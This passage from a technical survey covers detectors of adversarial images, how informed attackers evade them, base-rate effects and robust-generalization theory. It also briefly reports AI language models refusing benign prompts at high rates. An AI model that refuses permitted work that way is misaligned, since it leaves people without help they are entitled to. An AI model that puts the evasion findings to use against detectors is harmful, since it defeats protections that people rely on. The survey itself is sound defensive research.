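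These scores can be computed from clean images alone, but setting the threshold may still require attacked images. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues set their threshold using a mixture of clean and attacked images. For local intrinsic dimensionality, they train a small classifier on scores from several layers.

All four scores rely on an attack leaving the features in an unusual place, which it need not do. A detector that reads only one layer would give nearly the same score to a natural image and to a metamer that Feather and colleagues had matched to it at that layer.

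### Reconstruction

MagNet, the defense by Meng and Chen, includes a detector that needs no attacked images at all. It relies on an autoencoder, a network that learns to copy its input to its output through a simpler internal representation. After training on clean images, the autoencoder should reproduce similar images well and others badly. The score is the reconstruction error,

$$E(x) = \|x - \text{ae}(x)\|_p,$$

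where $\text{ae}(x)$ is the autoencoder's output and $p$ selects the distance measure. Meng and Chen treat this error as an estimate of the distance to the data manifold. They set the threshold on separate clean images, according to the false positive rate that the system can tolerate.

A very small perturbation may barely change the reconstruction error. MagNet therefore also compares the classifier's probabilities for the image and for its reconstruction, which can differ greatly even when the two images are close. If an image passes both tests, MagNet gives the classifier the reconstruction instead of the original, which removes many small perturbations.

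This design assumes that attacked images lie off the manifold and that the autoencoder has learned the manifold accurately. The on-manifold attacks of Stutz and colleagues violate the first assumption because they produce other clean letters.

Meng and Chen first tested MagNet against attackers who knew the classifier but not the defense. On handwritten digits, it flagged or correctly classified more than 99% of the images from nine of ten attacks. When they aimed a strong attack by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner at the autoencoder that rebuilds the images, accuracy was zero. Choosing at random among several autoencoders, so that the attacker could not predict which one was in use, raised accuracy to 80%. Meng and Chen point out that a classifier combined with MagNet is a new classifier, with its own errors for a fully informed attacker to find.

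### Stability under noise and transformations

Some detectors alter the image slightly and measure how much the network's output changes. Feature Squeezing, for example, smooths the image or reduces its number of color levels. Its score is the largest resulting change in the class probabilities, and it flags the image if the score is high. The assumption is that harmless alterations change the output more for an adversarial image than for a natural one.

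Crawford and colleagues found that after a standard attack, the network usually still gives the attacker's label when the image is randomly cropped, rotated or changed in color, but it rarely does so after an attack that avoids predictive patterns. A detector that looked for label changes under these transformations would therefore catch standard attacks far less often than attacks that avoid predictive patterns.

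An attacker can also make an image stable by moving it deeper into the region of the wrong class. Yu, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images*, turn this into a second test. Natural images tolerate random noise well, yet a gradient attack can change their label in a few steps. Yu and colleagues regard this combination, usually seen as a weakness of networks, as a signature of an untouched image. Their detector measures

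- the change in the class probabilities, $\Delta = \|h(x)-h(x+\eta)\|_1$, after adding Gaussian noise $\eta$
- the number of gradient steps $K$ needed to change the image's label, either to a chosen class or to any other class.

The detector flags an image if noise changes the model's output too much (a large $\Delta$) or if changing the image's predicted class takes too many steps (a large $K$). An attacked image just across a class boundary tends to fail the noise test, because noise easily pushes it back over the boundary. If the attacker moves the image farther from the boundary, it passes the noise test but takes more steps to change class again.

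On ImageNet, when attackers didn't know about the detector and could change each pixel value by up to 0.03, it caught at least 97.6% of attacks at a false positive rate of 5%. In the main experiments, an attacker who knew about the detector could change each value by up to 0.1, which often left visible distortion, and tried to pass all of the detector's tests at once. In the worst case, the detector caught 49% of these attacks at a false positive rate of 20%. Feature Squeezing caught almost none under the same conditions.

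The results also show that the two tests conflict as intended. With one setting of the attack, the noise test alone caught 58.5% of the images and the step test for a chosen class caught 20.5%. With a more aggressive setting, the noise test caught 6.6% and the step test caught 72.4%.

Yu and colleagues advise against using the detector where its assumptions fail, as happens on CIFAR-10. Their CIFAR-10 network tolerated only a tenth as much noise as the ImageNet network, and smaller images tend to lie farther from class boundaries. On CIFAR-10, the detector caught 37.4% of adversarial examples in the worst case, at a false positive rate of 20%. The detector is also slow because it has to attack every image it checks, which takes about five seconds for a clean image.

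### Detectors from 2026

Recent detectors use richer features and are more often tested against attackers who know about the detector. GeoDetect applies the four feature-space scores to vision-language models, which connect images with text. On a ResNet-50 version of CLIP, every score had an AUC of at least 96.6% on five image datasets when attackers ignored the detector and changed each pixel value by at most 8/255.

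The choice of score mattered more for ALBEF and TCL, two models that combine image and text features. For attacks on the combined features, the nearest-neighbor score had an AUC of 51.9% with ALBEF on ImageNet and 32.9% with TCL on Flickr30k, a collection of photographs with captions. In the TCL test, attacked images usually lay closer to the clean reference images than other clean images did.

The method's theory predicts the opposite. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues prove that attacked features lie farther from random clean features on average, but they assume that attacks push features more than three times as far off the manifold as clean features ever lie. An attacker has no reason to push features that far if a smaller shift causes an error.

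In *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) measure an image's similarity to a fixed list of general phrases in seven categories and condense the results into 43 numbers. These include measures of how the similarities spread over the categories, whether related phrases get similar values, how far the values depart from those of clean images, and how much they change after a slight shift or blur. A small network, trained on clean and attacked images, turns the 43 numbers into a score.

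On three image datasets, the detector's AUC was 91.0% to 99.95% when it was trained and tested on the same attack, and 90.1% to 99.8% when it was trained on one attack and tested on four others. This suggests that the detector depends less on the attacker using a known method, though all the attacks targeted the same classification scores of the same model.

*USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tests a batch of images instead of a single one. It compares how widely the features spread, and how they vary when noise is added to each image, in the batch and in a clean reference set. To set the threshold, it pools the two sets, splits the pool at random many times and recomputes the difference each time. It flags the batch if the observed difference exceeds 95% of the differences from the random splits. This keeps the false alarm rate at about 5% as long as clean batches come from the same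 distribution as the reference set.

With attacks of up to 4/255 on CIFAR-10, the method flagged every batch of ten attacked images. It flagged fewer batches when attacked images were mixed with clean ones. It caught 90% of 50-image batches containing 20 attacked images, but only 35% of those containing 10. An attacker who sends one image among many could therefore pass unnoticed. Zhou and colleagues also state that they test whether two distributions are equal rather than whether there is an attack, so a harmless change in the kind of image may trigger an alarm.

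The table shows how each of the three methods performed against attackers who ignored the detector and attackers who optimized against it. The rows differ in models, data and attacks, so they don't show which method is best.

| Study | Setting and measure | Attacker ignores detector | Informed attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hasanebrahimi and colleagues | Nearest-neighbor score, CLIP with ResNet-50, Flickr30k, AUC | 99.99% | 67.8% |
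| Hasanebrahimi and colleagues | Local intrinsic dimensionality, same setting, AUC | 98.5% | 83.8% |
| Vashagh and Razavi-Far | Response profile, CIFAR-10, AUC | 98.9% | 82.4% |
| Zhou and colleagues | Batches of 10, CIFAR-10, share flagged | 100% | 81.8% |

Hasanebrahimi and colleagues describe their method as robust to informed attackers. The evidence for local intrinsic dimensionality is mixed. Its AUC stayed above 83% on a second collection of captioned photographs but fell to 31.6% for another version of CLIP on Flickr30k. The nearest-neighbor score never exceeded 74.5%. Zhou and colleagues' method recovers with more data, flagging 99.8% of batches of 20 from the informed attacker.

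A fourth method puts the informed attacker into the training itself. Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Learning to Verify*, leave the classifier unchanged and train a copy of it, the verifier, on images altered to fool the classifier and mislead the verifier too. The attack also makes the classifier's internal activations resemble a typical pattern for the wrong class, which they call a signature. The verifier learns to give these images their original labels. If the classifier outputs class $\hat{y}$, the score is

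$$A(x) = 1 - \pi(\hat{y}\mid x),$$

where $\pi(\hat{y}\mid x)$ is the verifier's probability for that class. Each class has its own threshold, which 5% of clean calibration images exceed.

On CIFAR-10, when informed attackers could change each pixel value by up to 8/255, 57.2% of the attacks that fooled the classifier also evaded the verifier. Most of the verifier's advantage over simpler detectors came from training against attacks, while the signatures mainly improved accuracy on clean images.

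The protection did not extend to attacks with an L2 limit of 3.0, which passed 95.6% of the time on CIFAR-10. These attacks were different in kind from the training attacks and also larger, since the training attacks had an L2 length of at most 1.74. On STL-10, whose images have nine times as many pixels, only 37.6% passed, probably because the same L2 length allows a smaller change to each pixel.

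### What the designs assume

| Design | Score | Data needed | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier for attacks | Probability of an attack | Clean and attacked images | Future attacks resemble the training attacks |
| Feature distance or density | Distance from clean features | Clean images, sometimes attacks for the threshold | Attacks leave unusual features |
| Reconstruction | Error of the rebuilt image | Clean images | Attacks leave the data manifold |
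| Stability | Change in output, or steps to a new label | Clean images for the threshold | Attacks respond differently to small changes |
| Batch test | Difference from a reference set | Clean reference images | Attacks are numerous and clean data do not shift |
| Verifier | Lack of support for the classifier's answer | Clean images and attacks made during training | The verifier resists attacks that fool the classifier |

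Most of these designs assume an attacker who starts from a clean image, changes it slightly, uses a known method and does not react to the detector. Goodfellow's unaltered photograph of an apple in a mesh bag breaks the first two assumptions, and a bag over a stop sign breaks the second. None of the scores measures intent, although a system that also examines a sender's earlier queries can use them as evidence.

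The assumption that attackers do not react to the detector has caused the most trouble. Aldahdooh and colleagues report that attackers who knew about the detectors defeated all ten of the early ones that Carlini and Wagner tested in 2017.

### Robust detection implies robust classification

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2022) proves that anyone with a detector robust at distance $\varepsilon$ can use it to build a classifier robust at distance $\varepsilon/2$, though the classifier may be far too slow to use. This limits how much easier it can be to detect small-perturbation examples than to classify them correctly. If they were a separate and recognizable kind of input, detecting them should be much easier.

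The idea comes from error-correcting codes. Suppose a sender transmits each bit three times, so that 0 becomes 000 and 1 becomes 111. The distance between two words is the number of bits in which they differ. A receiver can detect up to two flipped bits, because turning one valid word into the other takes three flips. Being able to detect errors up to distance 2 also lets the receiver correct errors up to distance 1. If the invalid word 001 arrives, for example, the receiver checks the words one flip away, which are 000, 011 and 101. Only 000 is valid, so the receiver decodes the message as 0.

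For images, let a detector $f$ output either a class label or "reject". It is robust on an image $x$ with true label $y$ at distance $\varepsilon$ if

1. it gives $x$ itself the label $y$
2. it either rejects or labels as $y$ every input within $\varepsilon$ of $x$.

The first condition rules out a detector that rejects everything. If $f$ gives an input $\hat{x}$ a label, the new classifier $g$ outputs that label. If $f$ rejects $\hat{x}$, $g$ searches for any input $x'$ within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ that $f$ does not reject and outputs the label that $f$ gives to $x'$. If there is no such input, $g$ guesses.

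Suppose that $f$ is robust on $x$ at distance $\varepsilon$ and that an attacker moves $x$ to some $\hat{x}$ at most $\varepsilon/2$ away. If $f$ gives $\hat{x}$ a label, the second condition guarantees that the label is $y$, so $g$ is correct.

If $f$ rejects $\hat{x}$, the search cannot come up empty. The original image $x$ lies within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$, and the first condition says that $f$ accepts it. The search may find a different input $x'$, but by the triangle inequality,

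$$d(x,x') \leq d(x,\hat{x}) + d(\hat{x},x') \leq \frac{\varepsilon}{2}+\frac{\varepsilon}{2} = \varepsilon.$$

The second condition therefore applies to $x'$ too. Since $f$ does not reject $x'$, it must label it $y$, and $g$ is again correct.

So $g$ is robust at $\varepsilon/2$ on every image where $f$ is robust at $\varepsilon$, and its robust accuracy is at least as high as the detector's. It also classifies at least as many clean images correctly, because it copies every label that $f$ gives. $g$ needs no more training data than the detector. It is slow because searching for an accepted input near a rejected one can be intractable when the detector is a neural network.

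The reverse also holds. Given a classifier that is robust at $\varepsilon/2$, a detector can reject any input that has a differently labeled point within $\varepsilon/2$. Suppose an attacker moved $x$ by at most $\varepsilon$ and the detector accepted the result with a wrong label. The midpoint between $x$ and the attacked image lies within $\varepsilon/2$ of both. Since the detector accepted the attacked image, the midpoint must have the same wrong label, which contradicts the classifier's robustness on $x$.

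This detector gains robustness but loses clean accuracy, because it also rejects clean images that lie too close to a boundary. The most robust CIFAR-10 network in Bunzel's comparison would yield a slow detector with a robust accuracy of about 75% at 16/255, twice the original limit. But the detector would also accept and correctly label only about 75% of clean images, while the network alone classifies 93.6% correctly.

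### Twelve implausible claims

Tramèr used the theorem to check 14 published detectors. If a detector's results held against every attack within $\varepsilon$, they would imply that a classifier exists with at least the same robust accuracy at $\varepsilon/2$. He could then compare that accuracy with that of the best existing classifiers. When a paper gave only separate error rates, he calculated a lower bound on the claimed robust accuracy by subtracting the false positive rate, the share of missed attacks and the ordinary test error from 100%.

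For 12 of the 14 detectors, the implied classifier was more robust than any known one, often by a wide margin. One CIFAR-10 detector had a claimed robust accuracy of 75% at an L2 distance of 2.9. This implies a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at half that distance, 1.45, where the best known classifier reached 30%. Another detector was claimed to work on handwritten digits changed by an L2 distance of up to 8.9, which is more than the average distance from a digit to the nearest digit of another class. An attacker allowed changes that large could often replace the digit with a real one of a different class, so no detector could do as well as claimed.

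The method of Yu and colleagues is narrowly among the 12. Its worst-case results imply a robust accuracy of at least 7% on ImageNet, compared with 5% for the best classifier.

Even given the theorem, the other claims could be true, but the detectors would then have led to a breakthrough in slow but robust classification, which Tramèr considers unlikely. Adversarially trained networks can already reach 100% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images, so they seem to be limited by the amount of data, which the construction does not increase. A simpler explanation for the claims is that most of the papers tested a few fixed attacks and treated the results as covering all attacks. Other researchers later broke several of these detectors.

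Results with proven guarantees fit the theorem closely. One classifier has a proven robust accuracy of 39% on CIFAR-10 at 4/255, so the theorem implies that a slow detector can reach 39% at 8/255. The best proven robust accuracy for a fast detector was 37%.

The same check is useful for the 2026 detectors that judge single images. Applied to the verifier's CIFAR-10 results, it gives a robust accuracy of about 30% at 8/255. That is well below the 79% that Tramèr lists for the best classifier at 4/255, so the verifier's claim is plausible. If GeoDetect's perfect AUC on CIFAR-10 held against every attack within 8/255, it would imply a slow classifier that loses almost no accuracy to changes of 4/255, which is less plausible. The theorem does not directly cover Zhou and colleagues' method, because that method raises an alarm about a batch without identifying the attacked images. The theorem also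 requires a distance that satisfies the triangle inequality, and the usual measure for adversarial patches, the number of adjacent pixels changed, does not satisfy it.

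## Whether detectors recognize attacks or only difficult inputs

Most published detection rates come from one kind of test. A researcher attacks a set of clean images and measures how well the detector separates the attacked copies from the originals. The network classifies most of the originals correctly, and many studies keep only the attacked copies that it misclassifies. A high score in these studies therefore does not show whether the detector recognizes attacks or only inputs that are difficult for the network.

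Suppose a network is 95% accurate on clean images, and a hypothetical detector flags every wrong answer and nothing else. It flags all the successful attacks and 5% of the clean images. Counting ties as half, its AUC is

$$0.95\times 1 + 0.05\times 0.5 = 97.5\%.$$

The flags contain no information about who made an image, although most papers would present the result as excellent. If the clean group contained only ordinary errors, the AUC would be 50%.

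### Clear and turbid inputs

Echauz, Kenemer and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Detector Health Management under Adversarial Campaigns*, call an input "turbid" for a given model if the model gets it wrong and "clear" if it gets it right. Every successful attack is turbid by definition, while turbid inputs are rare in normal use. They argue that the standard experiment detects this imbalance. In their view, nobody can measure intent from an input, just as nobody can tell from it whether the person who made it was left-handed.

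A detector cannot tell from an untouched photograph whether it was sent as an attack, since an attacker and an honest user can send identical pixels. Altered images can provide more information because attack algorithms leave patterns in them. These patterns are evidence of the method used, from which an investigator may infer intent.

Echauz and colleagues use a one-dimensional model to show what can go wrong when a system acts on a detector's flags. Each input is a single number $s$, drawn evenly from −10 to 10, and its true label is positive with probability

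$$P(y=1\mid s) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}.$$

The best possible classifier predicts "positive" when $s$ is above zero and "negative" otherwise. It is wrong on 6.9% of inputs, most of which have $s$ close to zero, where the two labels are almost equally likely.

Now add a detector for turbid inputs, designed for equal numbers of clear and turbid ones. At a given $s$, the odds that the classifier is wrong are $e^{-|s|}$. Balancing the two groups multiplies these odds by 0.931/0.069, or about 13.4, so the detector flags an input when

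$$13.4\,e^{-|s|} > 1, \quad\text{that is, when } |s| < 2.597.$$

This detector is decent by the usual measures, since it flags 90% of the errors and 21% of the correct answers. But reversing the classifier's decision on every flagged input, the obvious response when there are only two labels, cuts accuracy from 0.93 to 0.79. Correct answers are so much more common than errors that, out of 1,000 inputs, the detector flags about 198 correct answers and 62 wrong ones.

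The same rule helps during a sustained attack. If half of all inputs are turbid, reversing the flagged decisions raises the classifier's accuracy from 50% to about 84%. In this model, reversal improves accuracy when more than roughly 19% of inputs are turbid.

The loss in normal use comes partly from the model's design. The classifier already makes the best possible use of $s$, and the detector receives only $s$, so reversing the classifier's answers could not have improved its accuracy. A detector for photographs can use patterns that the classifier ignores. Echauz and colleagues, however, found a similar effect with a real network that separates handwritten 1s from other digits, where reversals raised the false positive rate almost tenfold. They conclude that protecting a model against single attacks is misguided, but this follows only if the system must always answer. If it instead sets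 the flagged inputs aside, the one-dimensional classifier is 99% accurate on the remaining 74%.

### Detectors tested on ordinary errors

A few studies have tested detectors on ordinary errors as well as attacks. *Natural and Adversarial Error Detection using Invariance to Image Transformations* uses one score for both. It compares the network's class probabilities $F(x)$ for an image with those for a transformed copy $t(x)$, such as its mirror image:

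$$D_{\text{KL}}\big(F(x)\,\|\,F(t(x))\big).$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. A high value suggests that the answer is wrong, whatever the reason.

Aigrain and Detyniecki (2019), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples and Other Misclassifications in Neural Networks by Introspection*, trained a small network to predict, from a classifier's raw class scores, whether the classifier's answer was correct. Their training data included attacks, images from unrelated collections, and errors they produced by pasting black patches onto test images.

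| Study | Data | AUC for attacks | AUC for other errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Natural and Adversarial Error Detection* | ImageNet, correct class among the top five | 96.6% | 82.3% |
| Aigrain and Detyniecki | Handwritten digits | 95.8% to 98.2% | 87.8% |
| Aigrain and Detyniecki | CIFAR-10 | 89.0% to 97.9% | 69.8% |

Both methods respond to errors that no attacker caused, but they detect attacks more easily. On ImageNet, attacked images also tended to have higher divergence scores than ordinary errors. So these detectors measure something besides whether the answer is wrong. Attacks are probably easier to detect because ordinary errors often have a stable cause. If a network mistakes a dragonfly for a banana because the photo contains a yellow shovel, the shovel is still there when the photo is flipped. A perturbation computed for one orientation may stop working after the flip.

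But an attacker can remove that difference. At a false positive rate of 1%, only 2% of targeted attacks evaded the mirror-image test when the attacker ignored it. When the attacker took the test into account, all of them evaded it, with changes that people still could not see. Focusing the comparison on the few most probable classes reduced the evasion rate to 53%, and the successful attacks then visibly distorted the image.

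Some attacks also produce images that are easier for the network than ordinary ones, if difficulty means low confidence. Aigrain and Detyniecki tried the simplest error detector, which flags images when the network's highest class probability is low. On one multi-step attack against the CIFAR-10 network, the detector's AUC was 14.4%, far below the 50% expected from guessing, because the network was usually more confident about the attacked images than about those it classified correctly.

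*AdvCheck* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2023) provides the most direct evidence that attack detectors respond to ordinary errors. It tested five attack detectors on 500 CIFAR-10 training images and 500 images altered to imitate weather, all of which the network misclassified. On average, the detectors flagged around 70% of each group. Their false positive rates on ordinary benign images ranged from 1% to 27%. The training images are the better control because a software testing tool generated the weather images.

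Chen and colleagues also built a detector without using any attacks. It uses how strongly the predicted class's score depends on each activation in one layer. They trained it on ten benign images and 200 images with random noise added until the network misclassified them. The detector caught at least 98% of the images from each of eight attacks and about 97% of the ordinary errors. Replacing the noisy training images with attacked ones made little difference. The detector evidently responds in much the same way to errors caused by noise and by attacks.

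Many of these attacks were very large, though. Several could change pixel values by 0.2 or 0.3, about six to ten times the usual limit of 8/255, so the similarity may be weaker for attacks of ordinary size.

### Random noise as a control

Other studies check whether a detector mistakes harmless noise for an attack. Kalaria, Hazra and Chakrabarti (2021), in *Detecting Adversaries, yet Faltering to Noise*, added random changes to handwritten digits and measured how well several methods separated the noisy digits from clean ones. The ideal AUC in this test is 50%, since noise is not an attack. MagNet, the reconstruction-based defense, scored 61%, and PuVAE, an image-cleaning method that the researchers adapted into a detector, scored 72%, so both confused noise with attacks to some extent. Defense-GAN, another method based on a generative model, scored 52%, as did the researchers' own detector.

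One detector rebuilds each image as a member of the class that the network predicted. If an attack makes the network label an image of a cat "dog", the detector tries to rebuild it as a dog, and the result fits the image badly. If the network still recognizes a noisy image of a cat, the detector rebuilds it as a cat, and the result fits well. But when the network mistakes an unaltered image of a cat for a dog, the result should also fit badly, because the detector checks whether the label matches the image, regardless of why the network chose that label.

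The noise test could not show this because the noise added almost no errors. The network misclassified 2.3% of the noisy digits and 2.2% of the clean ones, but it misclassified every digit in the attacked group, which included only successful attacks. The noisy and attacked digits therefore again differed in difficulty as well as origin.

Some studies use tests that exclude any new error caused by natural noise. *Feature-Filter* (2021) counts noise as natural only if it leaves the network's prediction unchanged, and *A Few Large Shifts* (Yun, Masukawa and colleagues, 2025) applies the same restriction in one experiment. With a threshold meant to flag 5% of clean images, the detector in that experiment flagged 4.5% of images with noise of up to 8/255, but 17.5% when the noise was four times as large.

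In a second experiment, they applied the threshold set on clean images to images with several harmless changes. The detector flagged 5.2% of images with altered brightness and 6.5% of blurred ones, but 35% of images with strong noise and 79% of heavily pixelated ones. Setting a new threshold for each kind of image brought every rate back to about 5%. This works if the developer knows in advance that a camera will produce pixelated images. If images become heavily pixelated without warning, the detector will report most of them as attacks.

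*Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026), by contrast, reports an AUC of 99% in a test with Gaussian noise from a standard set of corrupted CIFAR-10 images, and concludes that its detector does not mistake natural corruption for an attack. Some detectors may well respond to more than noise. But a single AUC for all the noisy images does not show how a detector treats the ones that the network misclassifies.

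### A test with four groups

To tell whether a detector responds to an image's origin or its difficulty, a study would need at least four groups of images for the same network. The table lists what three idealized detectors would flag in each group.

| Group | Detector of errors | Detector of altered images | Detector of attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered, classified correctly | No | No | No |
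| Unaltered, misclassified | Yes | No | No |
| Randomly corrupted | Only if misclassified | Yes | No |
| Successfully attacked | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The usual test includes only the first and last rows, where all three detectors behave identically. The two middle rows tell them apart.

The researcher would set the threshold on the first group, then report the share flagged in each of the others and the AUC for separating attacks from ordinary errors. Matching attacks and ordinary errors on the network's confidence would help, because a detector could otherwise succeed by measuring confidence.

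*When Not to Classify* (2017) gave the noise in its corrupted images the same mean and variance as the changes made by a single-step attack, so the detector could not rely on the size of the alteration. But random noise of that size seldom causes an error, so a single group of noisy images usually cannot match an attack in both size and difficulty. A study would need one group matched for size and another matched for difficulty.

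Failed attacks would make a useful fifth group because the network classifies them correctly despite their adversarial origin. A detector of attacks would flag them, but a detector of errors would not.

Chen and colleagues come closest to this design. They include correctly classified images, ordinary errors and attacks, but they use random noise to train their detector rather than to test it separately for false alarms. Even a detector that passed the full test would have learned only to recognize certain ways of altering images. An attack that selects an existing error would still belong in the second row.

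### Base rates

In deployment, the groups also differ greatly in size. In an invented example, a million inputs contain 100 attacks and 30,000 ordinary errors. A detector flags 95% of the attacks, 40% of the ordinary errors and 2% of everything else.

| Kind of input | Number | Share flagged | Flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 100 | 95% | 95 |
| Ordinary errors | 30,000 | 40% | 12,000 |
| Everything else | 969,900 | 2% | 19,398 |
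| Total | 1,000,000 | | 31,493 |

Only about 1 in 330 flagged inputs is an attack. Even with no false alarms on correctly classified inputs, that would rise only to 1 in 127, because ordinary errors far outnumber attacks. The system is much more useful as an error detector, since about 38% of flagged inputs are errors of some kind, compared with 3% of all inputs.

The share of flags that are attacks rises quickly as attacks become more common. With 10,000 attacks and the same number of ordinary errors, nearly a quarter of the flags would be attacks.

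The best threshold also depends on the share of inputs that are attacks. Yun and colleagues calculated the accuracy of a CIFAR-10 classifier combined with their detector. They counted a clean image as a success only if the system accepted it and labeled it correctly, and an attacked image if the system either flagged it or labeled it correctly. When 1% of inputs came from a single-step attack, a threshold with a 1% false positive rate gave 91.6% accuracy, and one with a 10% rate gave 84.7%. When half the inputs were attacks, the first threshold gave 81.6% and the second gave 90.9%.

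### Evidence from outside the input

Evidence of intent has to come mostly from how an input reached the system. An attacker who cannot see a network's weights often must estimate the gradient by sending many slightly different copies of an image and comparing the outputs. Few ordinary users would send hundreds of such copies, so the series of queries can suggest an attack even though any one of them may look innocent.

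Stateful detection stores earlier queries and looks for new ones that closely resemble them. In *AdvMind*, Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) also try to infer which wrong label the attacker wants. They group an account's queries into batches, estimate the image at the center of each batch, and track how that center moves between batches. The direction of movement indicates the attacker's target class. The method identified this class with over 75% accuracy on average after fewer than three batches. Attackers who mixed in unrelated queries to hide the target needed over 60% more queries.

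"Intent" here means the target class, and the method does not establish why someone wants that label. A developer testing a product's robustness could send the same sequence of queries. Similar queries can also be innocent, such as successive frames of a video, and attackers have found ways to make their queries look less alike. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) therefore also examines how the model's answers change over time, because each query in a search for an adversarial example depends on earlier answers. An attacker who knows the weights, or who prepares the image on a similar network, may need only one query, leaving no sequence to analyze.

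Provenance, such as the sender's account, the device that took a picture or the history of a file, can help show whether a single query is an attack. In computer security, file reputation services sometimes supply the correct label within a second, although devices that are rarely online may wait days for it. Echauz and colleagues use these delayed labels to look for a campaign, meaning a series of attacks on one model. They track the distribution of the model's scores for each true class, because during a campaign errors can become common at scores where they used to be rare.

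Looking only for a surge of uncertain answers is less reliable. In a malware detection test, Echauz and colleagues added bytes to files until the model misjudged them with more than 97% confidence. None of the scores fell in the uncertain range, so only the delayed labels could have revealed the campaign.

Clusters of similar errors are also ambiguous, because a dirty lens or a new product on the market can produce them. Zhou and colleagues propose running their batch test on a queue of recent queries and sending suspicious batches to other defenses or to a person. An attack is more plausible if the unusual images all come from one new account, while similar images from thousands of unrelated users suggest that the data has changed.

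Filters for language models face a similar problem. Both the filters and the models' own refusals depend mostly on what a prompt is about, which may reveal little about who sent it or why. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example of "How to kill a python process", a harmless programming question that resembles a violent one. Researchers measure such mistakes as the share of safe prompts that a model refuses, as *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) does with 962 prompts from one collection and 214 from another. The rates vary widely between models. In *RefusalBench* (2026), which uses biology research prompts, Claude Opus 4.7 refused benign prompts 91.7% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 41.7%, though these figures rest on only 12 prompts with five attempts each. Three models from other companies refused less than 1% of the time across the whole benchmark, which also includes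 prompts outside the benign group.

### When the cause of an error matters

A system that can pass doubtful cases to a person often does not need to identify why an answer is likely to be wrong. A hospital that sends uncertain scans to a radiologist wants to catch errors from poor lighting, rare diseases and tampering alike. For this purpose, a detector should flag ordinary errors along with attacks.

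Developers have to test a detector on each kind of input. *A Unified Benchmark for the Unknown Detection Capability of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) tested detection methods on misclassified images together with images from outside the training distribution. Methods designed to detect one kind did worse on the other than simply using the network's highest class probability as a confidence score. Combining several separately trained networks worked best overall but still had trouble with unfamiliar images that resembled the training data.

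The possibility of an attack also affects which error detector is safe to use. When only natural errors are expected, the mirror-image study recommends a small trained network that reads the class scores for several transformed copies of an image, because nobody is looking for the network's weaknesses. On ImageNet, using this network raised the AUC from 82.3% to 88.4%. An attacker, however, might be able to make the network reject images that the classifier gets right.

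The cause matters more when retraining. Collecting more pictures can correct errors caused by fog, but an attacker who adapts to the network can respond to each new version, as Gilmer and colleagues pointed out. A developer who automatically adds flagged images to the training set also gives the attacker a way to influence the next version.

An investigation depends entirely on the cause, because a company needs evidence that someone was trying to produce the error before it closes an account or accuses a customer. In the invented example, acting on every flag would mean accusing about 330 senders for each attack found. A company could reasonably use the flag to decide whose query history to examine first.

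## What the evidence means for theories of generalization

If adversarial and ordinary errors have the same cause, a remedy for one should also reduce the other. Theories of generalization help test this because they explain when a classifier that fits its training data will also be right on new data. The standard theories cover only average error, but several newer ones also cover error under small perturbations.

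### What a generalization bound promises

A generalization bound limits how much worse a classifier can do on new data than on its training data. Von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Robustness*, start from a standard one. Let $\hat R(f)$ be the error rate of a classifier $f$ on $n$ training examples and $R(f)$ its average error on the distribution they came from. For a class $\mathcal{F}$ of classifiers with two labels, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every $f$ in $\mathcal{F}$ satisfies

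$$R(f) \;\leq\; \hat R(f) + \mathcal{R}_n(\mathcal{F}) + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{n}}.$$

The Rademacher complexity, $\mathcal{R}_n(\mathcal{F})$, measures how well the best classifier in the class can match labels chosen by coin toss. It ranges from near 0 for a very limited class to 1 for a class that can match any labels. With 50,000 examples and $\delta$ = 1%, the last term is about 1.5 percentage points. If the complexity were 0.03, a classifier with no training errors would have an average error of at most 4.5%. Large networks can memorize random labels, so their complexity is close to 1 and the bound permits any error rate. In practice, a test set gives a much better estimate of the average error.

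Even a tight generalization bound limits only the average error, not where the errors lie. Suppose that each input is a number drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, and that a classifier errs only when the number is within a billionth of a multiple of 0.01. It misclassifies one input in 5 million, so a test set of 10,000 has a 0.2% chance of containing an input it misclassifies. Yet every input lies within 0.005 of one that it misclassifies. If the number were one pixel value in a picture, an attacker could fool the classifier by changing it by less than a sixth of the usual limit of 8/255.

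No ordinary training method would produce this classifier, but it shows that a model can generalize excellently and still have errors close to every input. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) makes the more general point that adversarial examples do not conflict with standard generalization as long as their total probability under the data distribution is small. That probability can be zero for pixel attacks that leave the data manifold.

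### Why robust learning can need more data

The same kind of bound applies to worst-case error, and a network can generalize well by one measure and badly by the other. Schmidt and colleagues adversarially trained a network on CIFAR-10 until it classified nearly all its training images correctly under attack. On test images, its accuracy was about 87% without an attack and 47% with one. Part of this network's vulnerability is therefore a generalization failure in the traditional sense, because the resistance it learned on the training images only partly carried over to new ones.

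A simple model helps explain the gap. Each example has a label $y$ of +1 or −1 and consists of $d$ numbers, equal to $y\theta$ plus independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. Here $\theta$ is a list of $d$ numbers, each of which we can take to be +1 or −1, and the learner does not know it. The noise $\sigma$ equals $c\,d^{1/4}$ for a small constant $c$, so when $d$ is large, it is hard to infer the label from a single number.

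One training example is enough to learn an accurate classifier. The learner multiplies the example by its label, uses the result as weights $w$, and outputs the sign of $w\cdot x$ for a new input $x$. The score in favor of the correct label is then roughly

$$d + \sigma^2\sqrt{d}\,Z = d\,(1 + c^2 Z),$$

where $Z$ is a standard Gaussian number. If $c$ is small, the score is almost always positive.

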